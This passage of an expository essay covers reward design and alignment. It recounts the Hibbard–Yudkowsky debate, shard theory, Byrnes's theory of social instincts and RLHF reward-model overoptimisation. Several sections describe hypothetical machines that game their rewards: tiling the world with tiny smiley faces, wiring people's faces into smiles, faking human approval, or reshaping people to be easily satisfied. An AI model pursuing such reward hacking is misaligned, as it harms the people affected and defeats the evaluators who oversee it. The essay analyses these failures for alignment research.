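| Plans and keeps track of where it has already looked | 115.3 |

Planning with a model that could not represent the worm's position was far worse than not planning. The best weights for this bird were a = 0.147 and b = 0.989, so a move it had neglected for a long time earned nearly seven times as much as a worm. This worked because a bird that keeps visiting neglected squares soon comes across worms. But an evaluator that makes up for one learner's weakness can mislead a stronger learner. A bird that could keep track of where it had looked would not need the novelty bonus, yet if it received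 the same rewards, the plan that maximised its total could include detours past a worm to collect more of the bonus.

Some helpful rewards are less closely tied to one situation. Sorg and colleagues tested another bird in two worlds, each with an area that it could not predict well. They tuned a reward in one world to discourage the bird from entering such areas, and it worked nearly as well in the other. But in all these experiments, "best" means best for the learners and environments that the researchers simulated, much as a gull's response to eggs had been tested only on the eggs its ancestors laid.

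### Hibbard's proposal and the tiny faces

A search like this can tolerate thousands of failures because each one ends only a simulated life. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a reward for machines more intelligent than people. Developers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build what those machines had learned permanently into more powerful machines as a source of reward, positive when people were happy and negative when they were not. The more powerful machines would also learn to predict future happiness. Hibbard described the intended result as "unconditional love for all humans", in a passage Yudkowsky (2006) quoted in an email to him.

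Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the safety of advanced AI at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), had objected to the idea in 2003 on the SL4 mailing list. He wrote that a drug that made people euphoric would satisfy such a machine, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seem to work well until it had the power to replace people.

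Hibbard (2003) answered with an example from child development. Babies love their mothers because of simple values about touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds. As they learn, they build a model of the mother and her surroundings that connects those values to a rich set of others. Hibbard said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, and that he had never considered drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. He thought an intelligent machine would likewise learn to associate human happiness with friends, freedom and worthwhile work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction.

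Hibbard's reply describes something close to what seems to happen in people, but it leaves out a step. A world model can predict that a wife's voice will sound happy, and that a recording of it will sound exactly the same. If the sound is the reward, the model alone gives no reason to prefer the wife to the recording. Something must have attached Hibbard's affection to her rather than to the sound, and his reply does not explain what.

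The dispute resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that used the 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a network trained on smiling people would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face. If so, a superintelligence using that network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the assumptions contradictory because they made the machine intelligent enough to control a galaxy but not to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

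### Knowing the difference and being rewarded for it

Hibbard's reply does not settle the matter, because his 2001 design separated the machine's intelligence from its source of reward. A recogniser trained earlier supplied the reward, and the intelligence was in the machine that learned from it.

Suppose the recogniser gives a happy human face 0.95 points and a molecular smiley face 0.90, because nobody had any molecular smiley faces to train it on. Suppose also that the machine itself correctly identifies both, and that its reward is the total number of points. Ten billion happy people are worth 9.5 billion points, and a trillion trillion molecular faces are worth vastly more, so the machine makes the molecular faces without mistaking them for people. A male jewel beetle that tries to mate with a beer bottle has presumably been fooled. The machine would be more like an adult who drinks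 a diet drink for the sweetness, knowing that it contains no sugar.

Whether a system can tell a real smile from a counterfeit is therefore a different question from whether its reward depends on that difference. Yudkowsky made much the same point in June 2006, when he argued that the machine does not inspect its code and reject instructions that look wrong, because the code is the machine. He also explained why the recogniser's mistake would survive training. While the machine is weak, it cannot make molecular faces, so its trainers can never mark one as wrong. Once it can make them, the trainers' disapproval counts for little against the number of faces it can make.

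Hibbard (2006) had a better answer than the one about contradictory assumptions. He now rejected permanently fixed recognition and pointed to a design he had published in 2004. One learning process would keep refining the machine's recognition of people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when people agreed with it. A second would learn how to behave, and would be rewarded for the happiness that the first recognised. People agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face is not a human being, so a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify it correctly. The evaluator would improve along with the learner, and the reward would depend on whether a smiling face belonged to a person or was only a picture.

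Yudkowsky accepted that any such machine could tell the two apart, but he questioned how it would classify them. A picture does not contain the information that it counts as a good example, and many rules can fit the same training pictures but disagree about a new one. He also thought the two-layer design only moved the problem, because a machine could also counterfeit human agreement, for example with tiny loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

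Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Magical Categories* (2008). A black-and-white picture 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Any practical number of training pictures fits an enormous number of these sortings. The learner's *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others, determines which one it adopts. He gave the example, which he admitted might not be true, of a neural network that learned to detect cloudy days instead of camouflaged tanks because all the photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days.

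Late in the post, Yudkowsky assumes that the recogniser accepts exactly the human expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. Even then, the machine would behave well only while pleasing people was its easiest way to get smiles. Once powerful enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies. This objection is stronger than the one about molecular faces because it does not depend on misclassification. The recogniser would classify these smiles correctly, but they would no longer show that anyone is happy.

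### The error Hibbard accepted

By 2008 Hibbard wanted machines to learn to recognise people's long-term life satisfaction and to value that rather than smiles as such. A person whose face had been wired into a smile would presumably score badly on that measure.

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) identified a different fault in his 2001 proposal. A machine could increase its reward by changing people so that they were easier to satisfy, for instance by making them sincerely content with very little. Hibbard called this a case of a more general problem with reinforcement learning that Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had described, and said that a newer paper of his replaced the proposal. He still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong, but said that admitting this fault made the argument moot.

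The failure Hibbard accepted has the same structure as the one he had dismissed in 2003, when Yudkowsky suggested that drugging people would satisfy the machine. Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would associate drug addiction with unhappiness. This reply works for a drug that people would regret taking, but not for a change that also removes the regret. An evaluator could measure each person's satisfaction correctly at every moment and still reward the machine for making the change, unless it also scored how the satisfaction came about.

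Both men assumed that a machine would pursue whatever earned its reward. Turner questioned this assumption in 2022 by asking what goals a system rewarded for smiles would develop.

### Later readings

In the 2020s, critics of Yudkowsky argued that machine learning had gone better than *Magical Categories* led readers to expect. The post had mocked the idea of training a network on winning and losing chess games to produce a chess player. Networks trained on records of games now play chess, and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, uses a neural network to evaluate positions. When one critic asked a language model about the molecular smiley faces, it gave the answer Hibbard would have wanted. The critics concluded that the huge number of possible rules matters little, because training does not select among them at random and tends to find rules that people would also use.

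Yudkowsky's defenders reply that a correct answer shows only that the model has the concept. A system that optimized only for high ratings would also condemn the molecular faces, because human raters would mark down any other answer. The critics respond that "answers people rate highly" is also a subtle category whose boundaries nobody could write down, and that the models have learned it fairly well. The post had said that the real difficulty was conveying such boundaries.

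On that point the critics have the better case, at least for situations like those in the training data. Their evidence shows much less about what drives a system's behaviour, and it leaves open exactly which category the system learned. People who label pictures as happy sometimes make mistakes, and a network predicts their labels best if it learns what looks happy to them, mistakes included. The difference may hardly matter for ordinary photographs, but a powerful system rewarded for pictures that look happy to the labellers could look for cases where they are wrong.

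Yudkowsky's defenders also argue that timing matters. A machine may eventually understand human happiness better than people do, but that understanding can improve its reward only if someone connects the two. If the understanding comes late, developers may no longer be able to change what the machine pursues.

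## How genes could tie a drive to a concept not yet learned, 2020 to 2026

Most adults care about their friends and mind insults, so something in people connects reward with what they later come to understand. In the early 2020s, several people interested in AI safety tried to explain how this happens, partly because they hoped to connect a machine's motives to its concepts in a similar way.

Turner argued in 2022 that genes have no way to locate a learned concept in the brain, and gave the fear of death as one example. Turner thought it most likely that genes cannot refer to most such concepts at all, and that people's fears and loyalties grow out of simpler inborn parts. Daniel Lehrman's criticism of Lorenz in the 1950s made Turner slightly more confident of this. Lehrman had objected to calling a chick's pecking innate, because the movements develop gradually inside the egg and the label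 discourages people from studying how.

### Values that grow from simple rewards

Turner and another AI researcher, Quintin Pope, developed an account of these simpler origins called *shard theory*. Suppose a baby turns towards his mother's voice and she picks him up. Her warmth and touch are primary rewards, and they strengthen the brain activity that led him to turn, so he turns more readily the next time. A *shard* is a tendency like this one, built up by past rewards and activated in situations similar to those in which it formed. As the baby's world model grows, the shard begins to respond to his mother's footsteps and later to the thought of her in the next room. Once he can make plans, the shard makes him favour those that bring her closer.

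A wish for approval could grow in the same way. Adults are more likely to hug and play with a child who pleases them, so he acquires habits that please adults. By the time he can think about what other people think of him, he already has many habits that make them think well of him.

In temporal-difference learning, a learned value estimates future reward, so a learner that found an easier source of reward would have a reason to switch to it. Shard theory treats the shards as the person's values, and reward only as what built them. This would supply the step missing from Hibbard's reply to Yudkowsky. On this view, years of reward had built tendencies in Hibbard that favoured plans involving his wife, but none that favoured a tape recording of her.

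Values of this kind can also survive a change in how a person understands the world. People still love their dogs after learning that dogs are made of cells, and few think of their dog as a collection of cells when they walk it. Pope attributes this to learners having many overlapping ways of describing things and adding new ones alongside the old.

Shard theory is better at explaining how a value could form than at predicting which values will form. The wish for respect is very widespread even though childhoods vary enormously, so the theory has to trace that wish to rewards and situations that nearly all childhoods share.

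The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller raised a different objection, that human values are heritable. Twin studies attribute part of the variation in people's political attitudes, religious beliefs and many other values to genetic differences. Miller took this as evidence that genes shape values more directly than shard theory allows.

But heritability measures how much of the variation between people is associated with genetic differences, without showing how genes produce that variation. Suppose genes set how rewarding a baby finds a friendly voice, and the child learns to want approval through experience. If the genetic part of the wish for approval has a variance of 4 across a population and the part due to experience has a variance of 6, heritability is 4/(4 + 6), or 40 per cent, even though no gene refers to approval. Miller's evidence is therefore compatible with shard theory,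 as long as genes can change the strength of simple rewards or the way a brain learns.

### Picking out a concept by example

Other critics thought Turner had given up too early on a direct link. One suggested that genes could identify a concept by examples rather than by its location in the brain. The genome might store a handful of rough pictures of trees and, once the brain had developed, connect a circuit to whichever neuron responded most strongly to them. Ten black-and-white pictures, each 32 pixels square, would take 10,240 bits, a tiny part of the genome's capacity. The critic thought this method could find even the concept of death, by looking for the best match to something that follows grave illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other animals unable to act.

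Turner accepted that such a scheme was possible in principle but expected most to fail in practice, and pointed out that illness and unconsciousness are learned concepts too. Another participant noted that adults often have to explain to children that death is not a long sleep or a journey. If genes had connected fear to the concept of death, the fear should appear as soon as a child grasped the concept. People also have an ordinary reason to fear death, since it would end nearly everything else they value. The critic replied that the concept need not be the same for everyone, since even a person who believes in ghosts knows that a dead lion cannot bite.

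The critic's idea is difficult in practice because a brain would need some way to present the stored pictures to its neurons and compare their responses. It would be simpler if the pictures came from daily life and a crude detector marked the relevant ones.

### Cannell's crude detector

In reply to Turner, Jacob Cannell proposed a mechanism of this kind, called *proxy matching*. An inborn detector responds to a rough sign of something important while the brain is learning many concepts. The brain then finds the learned concept whose activity best matches the detector's and connects the inborn drive to it. Cannell's main example was imprinting.

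The match could improve on the detector, as in this example with invented figures. In 100 moments of a chick's life, its mother is near in 20. The detector fires in 16 of those and, by mistake, in 8 of the other 80. The learned concept "mother" is active in exactly the 20 moments when she is near, so it agrees with the detector in 88 of the 100 moments. Another concept, "swaying branch", is also active in 20 moments, but only 6 of them are moments when the detector fires, so it agrees with the detector in 68. The drive therefore attaches to "mother" and from then on avoids the detector's 12 mistakes, which were 4 misses and 8 false alarms.

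By the same arithmetic, the proposal could fail if a concept such as "large thing that moves near me" agreed with the detector in all 100 moments, because the drive would then attach to that concept. Matching works only if the learner has no concept that fits both the detector's mistakes and its successes, or has some reason to pass over such a concept.

Cannell's discussion with Byrnes suggests such a reason. A program could be trained to recognise cats from photographs that only a poor cat detector has labelled. Cannell thought the program would need a good model of what kinds of things exist, so that it could favour concepts that fit both that model and the labels. It might then reject a stuffed toy that would fool the detector, even if it had never seen one in training. Cannell also thought the brain should rely on the learned concept alone once it had learned it.

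More complicated drives might need several steps. In Cannell's account of jealousy, inborn detectors first attach attraction to a particular person. Other detectors, for signs such as eye contact, laughter and touch, then help pick out the idea that this person is attracted to someone else. Cannell thought the extra step would explain why people sometimes rage at objects but are less often jealous over them.

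Cannell thought the wish for status could come from a general drive to gain control over whatever affects us, which Cannell calls *empowerment*, without needing a detector of its own. Children learn to control their limbs, then discover that their parents' beliefs and moods decide much of what happens to them, and try to control those too. Byrnes doubted that one general drive could explain so much, since newborn bats constantly flap their arms and newborn humans do not, though flapping is equally useless to both at that age. Cannell attributed the difference to the shape of their arms. Byrnes also thought that some people care much more about status than others partly because of their genes, which would be odd if everyone sought it only because it is useful. Cannell answered that genes could alter the balance between curiosity and the drive for control, and so affect the wish for status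 indirectly.

### Sutskever's question and Marblestone's answer

The problem reached a wider audience on 25 November 2025, when Patel published the interview with Sutskever. Sutskever found it hard to imagine how genes could make people care about the result of a complicated computation involving a large part of the brain. He believed that social desires were inborn and had evolved fairly recently, which would mean that they were easy for evolution to add.

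Sutskever suggested that genes might make people care about activity at a fixed location in the brain, but he then rejected the idea. It relied on the fact that neurons in the cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, so those that deal with speech, for example, gather in one region, and most regions lie in roughly the same place in everyone. Patel raised the case of people born blind, as Turner had three years earlier. Sutskever thought children who lose half their brain to surgery were a stronger counterexample. They still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half, but a circuit that monitored a fixed spot in the missing half would have nothing to monitor. A circuit could still find the right neurons by what they do.

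About a month later, Adam Marblestone told Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that Byrnes had an answer of this second sort. Marblestone runs Convergent Research and formerly worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind. He imagined feeling ashamed because the AI researcher Yann LeCun had heard him describe LeCun's theory badly. Inborn shame evolved before LeCun or podcasts existed, yet the neurons that represent LeCun's annoyance must somehow get connected to it.

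Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The *Steering Subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits. The *Learning Subsystem*, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, learns within a lifetime. As Marblestone summarizes the theory, part of the Learning Subsystem learns to predict what the Steering Subsystem will do next. For example, one group of neurons might learn to predict a flinch, another a laugh and another the taste of salt. The neurons that matter for friendship are those that help predict the inborn responses to signs of friendliness. Marblestone called the theory "very speculative" and found it hard to say what the next experiment should be.

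### From the spider to the word "spider"

Byrnes described the problem in 2022 in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, which aimed only to show what kind of mechanism to look for. A fuller theory followed in 2024, and Byrnes published a revised preprint of it, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, in May 2026.

The theory starts with inborn detectors, like the one that makes mice flee from a diving bird. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes supposes that one such detector, for spiders, triggers fear in response to small, skittering shapes. A centipede can set it off, and it can miss a spider that sits still.

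The detector cannot explain why someone feels afraid on hearing that there is a spider behind him. Byrnes attributes the fear to a *short-term predictor*, a circuit that learns to predict an inborn reaction from the current contents of the world model. It receives input from many neurons, with no labels for what each one represents. When the reaction occurs, the circuit strengthens its connections from the neurons that were active just before. The predictor comes to respond to the neurons that represent spiders, the word "spider" or a cobweb, whichever neurons those happen to be. Its output alone can then trigger the reaction before any spider is in sight.

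Byrnes puts most of these predictors in the amygdala and nearby regions, and keeps the detectors separate. In the discussion with Cannell, Byrnes argued that visual signals pass through at least one stage of random mixing before they reach the amygdala. A circuit that learns its connections can cope with this mixing, but an inborn detector could not, because genes could not specify in advance which input would carry which signal.

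### Keeping the daydream out

Such a predictor will also learn from anything else in mind at the time. An earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* used the example of someone daydreaming about the singer Taylor Swift when a spider appears. The fear begins while the daydream is still active, so the predictor could learn to predict fear from thoughts of Taylor Swift.

A standard error-correcting rule shows how large the effect could be. Let each active idea have a weight w that starts at zero, let the prediction be the sum of the active weights, and let the target be 1 whenever the inborn fear occurs. After each trial, every active weight changes by a quarter of the error:

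w ← w + 0.25 × (1 − prediction)

The table compares two learners. When the spider appears, one thinks only of the spider, while the other always has the same daydream in mind as well.

| Trial | "Spider" active alone: weight | "Spider" and daydream both active: weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

In the second case, the fear learning is divided between the daydream and the idea of a spider. After five trials, the daydream alone produces nearly half of the full fear response, and the idea of a spider produces much less than it would have if the learner had been paying attention.

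Byrnes's solution is involuntary attention. The detector that triggers fear also makes the person look towards the spider and think about it, which pushes the daydream out of mind. The Steering Subsystem can also adjust how fast a predictor learns. In the earlier version of the theory, the fear predictor learned only while the person was paying attention to what was in view. Genes would then control what the predictor learns about without specifying any concept.

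Byrnes removed the daydream example in May 2026 because he decided it got the mechanism partly wrong and distracted from the main argument. He still thinks the problem is real and the brain solves it in roughly this way. The daydream in the table is also an extreme case. Someone who had a different daydream each time would attach much less fear to any one of them, and if a daydream later recurred five times without a spider, its value would fall from 0.48 to 0.11.

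### Reading another person's feelings

Another person's feelings, unlike a spider, have no shape that a detector can respond to. Byrnes proposes that the brain first learns to recognise its own feelings and then briefly applies the same circuit to someone else.

People learn concepts for their bodily feelings, such as tension or pleasure. The Steering Subsystem has its own signals for some of the same states. One kind of short-term predictor, which Byrnes calls an *interoceptive concept finder*, learns which concepts go with which signals. For example, it finds the concept of stress because that concept tends to be active when the body is under stress.

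Byrnes supposes that this predictor learns only while people are attending to their own bodies, although it keeps producing an output when their attention moves elsewhere. Without this limit, reading fiction could weaken what the predictor has learned. A reader absorbed in a novel may think about the hero's rage while feeling only slight anger. If the link from "rage" to real anger starts at full strength, 1, and the reader's own anger is 0.1, five such scenes would reduce the link to 0.31 under the rule above.

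Suppose Zoe walks into the room looking tense. Inborn detectors for faces, voices and other signs of people trigger what Byrnes calls the *social attention reflex*. For a fraction of a second, it turns the observer's attention towards Zoe and away from his own body. His concepts of feelings can then apply to Zoe, so his concept of stress becomes active, and the predictor that learned from his own stress responds. The reflex also opens a gate that is otherwise closed, so the Steering Subsystem receives the predictor's output as information about someone else.

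On this account, people don't need an inborn reward for seeing smiles. Children notice that they smile when they are pleased, so their world models connect smiling with pleasure. When they see someone else smile, that connection brings pleasure to mind. Byrnes doubts that people have inborn reactions to particular facial expressions, because blind people seem to have ordinary social intuitions.

Byrnes regards one limit of the method as a point in its favour. An observer can work out that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, but the observer's Steering Subsystem cannot react to this because it has signals for states such as pain, pleasure and arousal, and none for saxophones. The theory therefore predicts that social instincts respond directly only to what another person seems to feel, not to what that person sees or thinks.

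### From compassion to admiration

To turn such a reading into a motive, Byrnes adds two more inborn signals. One represents how far the other person counts as a friend or an enemy. It may depend partly on whether good things have happened in that person's company. The other is a brief surge of arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. In simplified form,

reward = F × A × P

where F runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, A is arousal, and P is the pleasure or displeasure that the other person seems to feel. The figures below are invented.

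| The other person | F | A | P | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour who is pleased | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| A boss who is equally pleased | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| A friend in pain | 1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.30 |
| An enemy in pain | −1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.30 |

The third row is compassion and the fourth is spite. In both cases the result is a primary reward, so it would not fade just because the friendship led to nothing else. The circuit gives this reward without a description of friendship or pain in others. It depends on concepts the learner has built, and its readings can improve as the learner's understanding does. A man who finds out that a compliment was insincere no longer thinks the speaker is pleased with him, so the same words stop producing the reward.

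Byrnes argues that the wish for admiration comes from the same circuit. The social attention reflex fires most strongly when someone makes eye contact with the learner, walks up and says "hey", or stares from across a room. At those moments, the other person is usually thinking about the learner. Much of the pleasure the circuit rewards is therefore pleasure about the learner, and she comes to want other people to feel good about her in particular. The earlier version suggested that the brainstem has a detector for eye contact and other signs that someone is paying attention to the learner. Such detectors could be very old, since a mouse needs to know when a fox has turned to look at it.

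Byrnes argues that one circuit could produce both compassion and a desire for admiration without making them equally strong, because the balance depends on when the circuit fires. Someone who hardly reacts to people in the distance but reacts strongly to eye contact would mostly learn to want admiration. Many autistic people find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it, which Byrnes suggests could leave them with ordinary compassion and a weaker desire for admiration. He also guesses that thrill-seekers and others with low arousal care more about status relative to compassion, but he has not checked this.

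Byrnes once thought people want admiration mainly from those they admire. He now thinks arousal matters more, so an intimidating boss's approval can excite even an employee who admires her only mildly. A parallel circuit that responds to signs of fear or submission in others could produce a wish to dominate them.

The simple circuit does not easily explain one of Byrnes's own examples, in which an acquaintance's political remark stings the listener. The acquaintance may well be enjoying herself, and if she counts as a friend, her pleasure should produce a positive reward. The sting would make sense if the remark made her briefly count as an enemy, or if the listener's brain treated her contempt as a kind of displeasure. The formula does not show which happens, and Byrnes expects the brain to have many other social circuits.

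### How well supported the theory is

Byrnes is less confident about the later parts of his theory. He considers the inborn detectors and short-term predictors "rock-solid" and feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and the reading of feelings. He describes the circuits for compassion and admiration as speculative and "oversimplified at best".

The experiments on chicks, newborn babies and gulls support the existence of crude inborn detectors. It has been clear since Pavlov that animals learn to react to signs of food or danger. The evidence is weaker for Byrnes's view of how much of the brain learns from scratch. *The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences*, an essay that draws on his work, calls that view "somewhat iconoclastic". Byrnes does not know where the interoceptive concept finder is, and lists several possible regions.

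In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), Chen and Macosko, two neuroscientists at the Broad Institute, adopt the division into learning and steering. They start from recent atlases of every cell type in the mouse brain. The cortex and cerebellum contain most of the neurons but relatively few types, which repeat across large areas. The hypothalamus and brainstem have far fewer neurons but many more types. Chen and Macosko think a learning system can grow by adding copies of the same parts, while each inborn drive or reflex needs its own special parts.

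They also cite experiments in which stimulating specific groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itching or the experience of social isolation, and case studies of people who felt shame or became extremely generous during stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus. These findings suggest that old, deep brain structures can trigger social emotions, but they don't show how a learned idea comes to activate those structures, which Byrnes's attention mechanism is supposed to explain.

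The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2024) puts less weight on fixed rewards. He argues that the reward process is more flexible than people generally recognise, and that the "legibility" of an abstract goal's proxies shapes the goal. If rewards are that flexible, a theory that connects concepts to a fixed set of inborn signals would be incomplete.

In 2014, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues reported that rats freed trapped companions only when they felt friendly towards them. This fits Byrnes's theory, but he accepts that a simpler mechanism could also explain such behaviour, such as rats finding another rat's happy squeak rewarding. He suggests testing the theory by finding the brainstem cells that detect faces, tracing where their signals go, and checking whether any of the targets control the social attention reflex. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, which he expects to be feasible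 within years, would help.

### Objections to Byrnes's theory

One reader argued that attention can't be what stops fear from spreading. If a spider lands on a friend in a dark basement, people look at both, but they don't become afraid of the friend. If it lands on an old exercise bike, they don't become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes had first replied that people mostly think about the spider then. He later conceded that this wasn't enough and accepted that people do become somewhat afraid of the bike.

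Byrnes argues that the fear is usually too weak to notice. Suppose the spider, the bike, the basement and the dim light are all active when the fear occurs. Under the rule above, each gets a weight of 0.25 from a single trial. A different bike in a bright gym would produce a quarter of the full response, while the same bike in the same dim basement would produce three quarters, even without a spider. Five uneventful visits to the gym would reduce the bike's weight to 0.06. Spiders on five bikes in five different places would increase it instead. Byrnes thinks this matches his own experience, but his explanation also makes the theory harder to refute, because it allows for fears that nobody notices.

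Another commenter wondered whether the brain could escape a painful signal by changing the concepts behind it. If the neurons that represent "she is in pain" gradually changed, a predictor that had learned the old pattern would stop responding. Seeing other people in ordinary life would keep correcting the link, but a person who saw no human face for months might lose their compassion. Byrnes replied that no firm prediction follows from the theory, because nobody knows how fast such changes would happen. He suggested that learned concepts remain fairly stable after early childhood, since adults can recall and understand memories from decades earlier. That evidence is indirect, because recall could also survive if the circuits that read a memory changed along with it.

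The same commenter asked why people don't make themselves happy by imagining that everyone around them is happy. Byrnes answered that people cannot simply choose what to believe. Someone at a desk in Boston cannot sincerely think he is diving off Madagascar, and someone who knows Sally is miserable cannot directly think she is happy. People do sometimes talk themselves into such beliefs, with effort and mixed success. Byrnes also thinks that wishing Sally were happy does not activate the circuit the way believing it does, but he declined to explain why in public.

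If a friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, the circuit gives people a reason to think about something else. Byrnes agrees that this happens, for example when people burn out in jobs caring for trauma victims or stop seeing a friend who is always miserable. He is more puzzled that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. Involuntary attention may be part of the answer, since a cry or a stricken face can hold someone's attention before they decide whether to look. People also cannot get rid of the knowledge that a friend is suffering just because it hurts. In Byrnes's theory, the world model learns by predicting what will happen, and reward influences its contents only indirectly.

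## Reward models and the policies that outgrow them, 2020 to 2026

When developers train a language model on human feedback, the reward model can be much smaller than the policy. The largest version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the reward model that scored its answers had 6 billion.

### A small judge for a large model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives two practical reasons for using a smaller reward model: it saved a lot of computing, and training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

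About 40 contractors supplied the preferences. They ranked between four and nine answers to each request, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns a lead in points into a probability. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by two points, 0.69 if the two answers tie, and 2.13 if the preferred answer trails by two points. A pair in the wrong order by two points also changes the scores about seven times as strongly as a pair in the right order by the same margin. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 points to every answer would leave it unchanged.

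The contractors agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of pairs, so their judgements gave the reward model a rough guide to quality. OpenAI also included the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues had shown the need for some restraint in 2020, when they optimised a summarising model too hard against its reward model and people judged its summaries to be worse.

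### Overoptimisation

*Overoptimisation* means training a policy against a proxy score past the point where true quality starts to fall. Measuring it with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

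They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the policy itself. The researchers measured how far each method had moved from the original policy by the *KL divergence*. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

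best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α measures how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β measures how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the proxy. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
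| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve's slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the gold score peaks at α²/(4β) = 1. Choosing from 60,000 answers therefore gives a lower gold score than choosing from 10, although the chosen answer has a higher proxy score. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with 60,000.

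One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. With 100 answers, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge, so the gold model was evidently a crude evaluator too.

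Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. A striped rod could draw more pecks from gull chicks than a gull's head for the same reason. Random error in the proxy does not explain the decline. If the error varies as much as true quality does, and both are bell-shaped, an answer that scores two points above average on the proxy is, on average, one point above average in true quality. True quality then rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it keeps rising. Larger proxies had a lower β, and training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing.

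Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so the maximum gain rises by only about 41 per cent. Allowing K to grow faster than log M risks overoptimisation. The formula fitted experiments in which a reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons for much smaller proxies.

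The proof assumes that the original policy chooses answers independently of their quality, so all the learner's information about quality comes from the comparisons. A pretrained language model may have much more information about quality than the comparisons provide.

### Accurate judges that train poorly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that choosing a reward model for its accuracy is not enough, even if overoptimisation comes from the model's mistakes. Accuracy, the usual measure of those mistakes, is the share of pairs that the model ranks in the right order.

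Reinforcement learning raises the probability of an answer according to how far its score exceeds the average. Suppose one reward model scores a bad, a fair and a good answer 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. It ranks them correctly, but the good answer is only 0.01 above average, so the policy barely changes. A second reward model scores them 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7. It wrongly ranks the fair answer above the good one, but it puts the good answer 0.13 above average and the bad one 0.37 below, so the policy changes much more.

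Razin and colleagues showed that the minimum time needed for a given improvement grows as the variance of the reward model's scores shrinks, in proportion to variance^(−1/3), so a thousandfold drop in variance makes that minimum ten times longer. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models. One ranked every pair correctly and had a score variance of 0.11, while another ranked only 66 per cent of the policy's own answers correctly and had a score variance of 0.63. True reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. Early in training, a proxy worked better than the true reward.

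The proxies' advantage is temporary. With longer training, true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell, so accuracy still protects against overoptimisation. The average of variance and accuracy predicted early improvement better than either alone. The best reward model also depended on the policy, because a reward model that gives clearly different scores to one policy's answers may give nearly equal scores to another's.

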